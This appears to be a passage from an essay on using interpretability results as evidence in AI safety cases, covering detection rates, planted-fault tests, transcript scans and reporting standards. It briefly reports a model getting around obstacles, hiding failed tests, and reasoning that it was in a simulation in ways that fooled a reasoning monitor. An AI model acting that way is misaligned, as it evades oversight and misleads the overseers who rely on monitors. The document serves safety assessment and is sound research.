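Each needs its own evidence, and interpretability usually bears on the first. Not all developers use the term, but some publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview examines whether the model's autonomous actions pose a significant risk of contributing to serious harm. Its main findings are that the model appears to be the best aligned Anthropic had released, though it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and that monitoring had improved.

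An interpretability result can play three different parts in such an argument.

| Use | Example | What the result must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for further tests | A feature linked to deception is active when the assistant edits test files, so the team inspects those edits | The feature is active more often there than in similar, innocent edits |
| Support alongside other evidence | Behavioural tests find no sabotage, and neither does a probe on the activations | The probe's hit and false alarm rates, and evidence that it catches cases the behavioural tests miss |
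| Sole support | The company switches off its monitors because an inspection of the model found nothing | A very high hit rate on the deployed model, for every kind of fault that matters, including kinds that nobody planted |

A mistaken lead wastes some of the team's time. A mistake in the last row removes the monitors from a model that sabotages code.

### Finding a fault and finding none

The claim "we found a deceptive feature" needs less evidence than "we looked and found none", because it concerns a single feature that other people can examine. The tests are still demanding. Researchers have to show that the feature is active when the model deceives someone, not only when it reads about a liar. If they also claim that the feature contributes to the deception, they have to change it and compare the effect with that of changing other features by the same amount.

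The second claim covers everything that the tool might have missed. Its strength depends on the hit rate h and the false alarm rate a, together with the probability p that the model had a hidden fault before anyone looked:

P(fault | clean result) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, so p is 10%, and a tool wrongly flags 10% of the sound models as faulty. The tool clears the other 810 sound models, along with any faulty ones it misses.

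| Hit rate | Faulty models cleared | Sound models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

With a hit rate of 80%, a clean result cuts the probability of a fault to about a quarter of what it was. With a hit rate of 40%, most of the original risk remains. The tool in the last row flags faulty models no more often than sound ones, so a clean result from it does not lower the probability of a fault. A report could still truthfully state that the inspection found nothing.

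An alarm from the 80% tool is also inconclusive. The tool flags 80 faulty models and 90 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of being faulty. That easily justifies further tests, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that the model is deceptive.

Nobody knows the true value of p for a new model. If it were 50%, a clean result from the same tool would leave an 18% chance of a fault. A developer should therefore report both rates, h and a, along with its conclusion. An assessor can then multiply their own prior odds of a fault by (1 − h)/(1 − a), which is 0.22 for the 80% tool, to get the odds after a clean result.

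### How well anyone can know the hit rate

The usual way to estimate h is to plant faults and count how many the tool finds. Suppose we plant 60 and the tool finds them all. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the tool could still miss nearly one fault in 20. To lower that limit to 1%, the tool would have to find 299 faults out of 299.

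This calculation treats the 60 cases as independent. Many benchmarks plant the same behaviour in several models, and a tool that finds one copy may well find them all. If the 60 cases were ten copies each of six behaviours, and the tool always found either every copy or none, they would count as only six successes. The tool could then miss as many as 39% of behaviours.

Even a large and varied test only covers faults like the planted ones. For example, a tool might detect 95% of faults that resemble the planted ones and 20% of all others. If the chance of a fault before the test is 10% and the false alarm rate is 10%, a clean result leaves a 0.6% chance of a fault when every real fault resembles the planted ones, and a 5% chance when only half do. Adding more planted cases of the same kind would not show which figure is right.

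Searches of transcripts have the same problem. In July, Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. In August, a fourth incident turned up in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This scan found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

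The scan found all four known cases, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with missing up to 53% of such cases. All four also came from exercises built by the same outside company, so they may have been unusually alike. The scan's very wide coverage is reassuring because the first search failed by looking in too few places. Coverage is much weaker evidence of how often the scan overlooks an incident in a transcript it reads.

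### Adding to other evidence

Developers rarely rely on a single test, so they need to know what an interpretability tool adds to their other tests. If a behavioural test and a probe each detect 80% of faults and give false alarms for 10% of models without a fault, a clean result from either one lowers a 10% chance of a fault to about 2.4%. A clean result from the other lowers it to about 0.5% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 2.4% if the two always give the same answer.

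Methods that rely on a model's own words can easily fail on the same cases. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a task ends would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's argument that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. This is a good reason to want evidence from activations, since a probe's output does not have to depend on that argument. But if researchers train the probe on cases labelled by the same monitor, it will probably learn the monitor's mistakes too.

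Researchers can plant faults to measure how much two methods overlap. The figure to look for is a method's hit rate on the faults that other tests miss. If behavioural tests find 48 of 60 planted faults, a probe that finds the same 48 also has a hit rate of 80%, but it is no use to a developer who already runs those tests. A probe that finds only 20, including nine of the 12 that the behavioural tests missed, is much more valuable, even though its overall hit rate is only 33%.

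### What sole support would take

Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails catastrophically less than once in a million runs, testers need about three million runs without a failure, on inputs that represent real use. A model could also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to estimate such probabilities from the model's internals. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, outlines the plan:

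1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use this structure to improve a mechanistic estimator, a procedure that predicts the model's behaviour from its internal workings.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs that the model will receive, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

If this worked, it could estimate the risk of a failure that has never occurred in any test, which is what an argument based only on interpretability would need. Winer presents it as a hope and lists what it still requires. The third step would fail if real users sent inputs that the description left out. In the fourth step, training could lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors while leaving the real risk unchanged.

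Other researchers doubt that a deep enough understanding is achievable at all. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a podcast interview with him. Nobody has shown that a current method can support a safety claim about a leading model on its own, so any safety case that relies on one alone should fail review.

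### Three proposals for better reporting

Several groups have proposed rules that would make interpretability claims easier to check. Lin and Liu, whose audit found no paper with a section on its causal assumptions, want every paper that makes a causal claim to do five things. Take a paper claiming that an SAE feature makes a coding assistant hide failed tests, because switching the feature off stops the hiding. Under their rules, the authors would have to:

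1. State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it, here switching the feature off and comparing the result with switching off others.
3. List the assumptions, for example that the SAE has found a direction the model itself uses, and that the feature is not a blend of several simpler ones.
4. Test at least one of these, perhaps by training an SAE of a different size and checking whether the feature reappears.
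5. Explain what would be left of the claim if an assumption failed. Here it might shrink to "removing this direction stops the hiding on these prompts".

The fourth step can easily change a conclusion. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. These rules are modeled on econometrics, where researchers still argue about causes but have to state the assumptions their conclusions need. The weakness is that authors have to test only "at least one" assumption, so they can test the one they are surest of and merely list the others.

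*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers specify the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions an explanation must answer, the form it may take, and the measure of error. They should report how much error remains, how much the result varies between seeds, datasets and model checkpoints, and how it compares with null baselines. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report them all instead of picking one.

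Authors could still choose a task that favours the explanation they prefer, as long as they disclose the choice. But they cannot make a perfect explanation look unique by asking fewer questions. An explanation that answers all the original questions correctly also answers any subset of them correctly, so dropping questions can only add perfect explanations.

Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. They propose continuing public review, guidelines they hope to draw from it, and a system that would record which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. Of these, the system could help safety assessors most, because if an experiment failed to replicate, everyone relying on it could see which parts of their argument had lost support.

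| Proposal | What it would help an assessor find | What the assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Unstated assumptions behind a causal claim | Evidence that the untested assumptions hold |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Results that are unstable, not unique, or no better than those from a random network | Evidence that the chosen questions are the ones that matter for safety |
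| Lan and colleagues | Failed replications and later criticism | Enough people willing to do the checking |

All three deal mainly with claims in research papers, and none sets a hit rate that a tool must reach before a developer relies on it. Lan and colleagues' sample guidelines come closest, advising a check of an SAE feature's recall because a feature said to represent a concept may stay inactive on some examples of it. An assessor who used such a feature as a monitor would need to know its recall on the deployed model.

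### Cost, checklists and exploration

Stricter standards would usually add little work to research papers, because most null baselines take little compute and, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. Measuring a tool's hit rate takes much more work. Each planted behaviour means training another version of the model, and training 299 versions of a leading model would be a very large undertaking. Smaller models take less compute, but the developer then has to show that the hit rate carries over. It therefore makes sense to reserve careful measurement for results that would change a decision about release or monitoring.

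Checklists can also create false confidence. An author could copy a standard paragraph of assumptions into every paper, and a busy reviewer could mistake it for evidence. Lan and colleagues warn about this. They want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and they don't want anyone to trust an auditing system before it has been tested in practice. It would be easy to design a test in which reviewers apply the checklist to older papers, without knowing which ones later replicated, to see whether it distinguishes those that did from those that didn't. Until someone does this, a completed checklist shows that authors considered the right questions, but it shows little about whether they answered them correctly.

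The objection about exploratory research is harder to settle. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post criticising DeepMind's new approach, argues that interpretability research has disadvantages that simpler methods avoid, yet has to compete with them on the same measures, so the work that scores well survives and understanding is neglected. This could well be true of research funding, and it is a reason not to demand practical gains from every project. Lindsey notes that Anthropic's team has kept a programme of basic science alongside its safety work.

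The argument for letting exploratory papers report untested ideas has much less force once somebody cites a result as evidence that a model is safe. A developer who uses a feature from an exploratory paper to argue that a model is honest becomes responsible for testing that feature. Making the developer responsible protects early research and still prevents untested ideas from entering a safety case unnoticed.

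### Claims that became narrower

Researchers sometimes reduce a claim to what the evidence supports. Heap and colleagues first released their comparison of trained and random networks as "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" and later retitled it "Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers".

The first title is about what SAEs can do, and suggests that the random networks contained something to interpret. The second is about the measurements, as the evidence was, and leaves open whether SAEs find anything real in trained models. It is still slightly too broad, because the results came from one family of models. A safety team that read only the first title might have given up on SAEs altogether, whereas the second would correctly have led it to distrust a particular kind of score.

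Anthropic corrected a conclusion that had more immediate consequences. It in effect changed "Claude believed that it was in a simulation" to "Claude stated that it was in a simulation, and several tests suggest that its reasoning was biased towards saying so". The original claim made the incidents look like a network configuration problem, but the correction meant there was also a problem with the model, which isolating the test environment would not fix. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such a strong claim about belief from the model's words alone, and attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

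### What an assessor should ask for

Someone reviewing a safety case that includes an interpretability result can ask the developer for the following.

- **The decision that depends on the result.** The developer should state what it would do differently if the result turned out to be wrong. If the answer is "nothing", the result is background and needs little checking. If the answer is "keep the monitors on", it needs a great deal.
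- **Both error rates, with the cases behind them.** This means the hit rate and the false alarm rate, the number of planted faults, how many different kinds there were, and any kinds that the developer left out.
- **Tests on the deployed model itself.** A probe fitted to an earlier checkpoint may stop working after further training, and a hit rate measured in short conversations may not hold for an agent that works for 30 hours. The tests should use the final weights, with the same tools and instructions that the model will have in use.
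- **The score of the cheapest alternative.** The developer should give a simpler method the same data and effort, and report which faults only the interpretability tool found.
- **Any use of the tool in training.** If the developer trained the model to satisfy a probe or a monitor, a clean result from it means less, as it did when Google's training pressure reached a model's written reasoning. A second tool that played no part in training would provide better evidence.
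- **Review by people who did not build the tool.** They need access to the model, the failed experiments and the staff, and the freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents gives METR a wide range of transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The UK institute's investigation also came from outside the company, although it concerned an incident in the institute's own test.
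- **A preserved copy of the model.** After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved. A developer that expects interpretability to explain a future failure has to keep the weights, and must be able to run them when investigators arrive.
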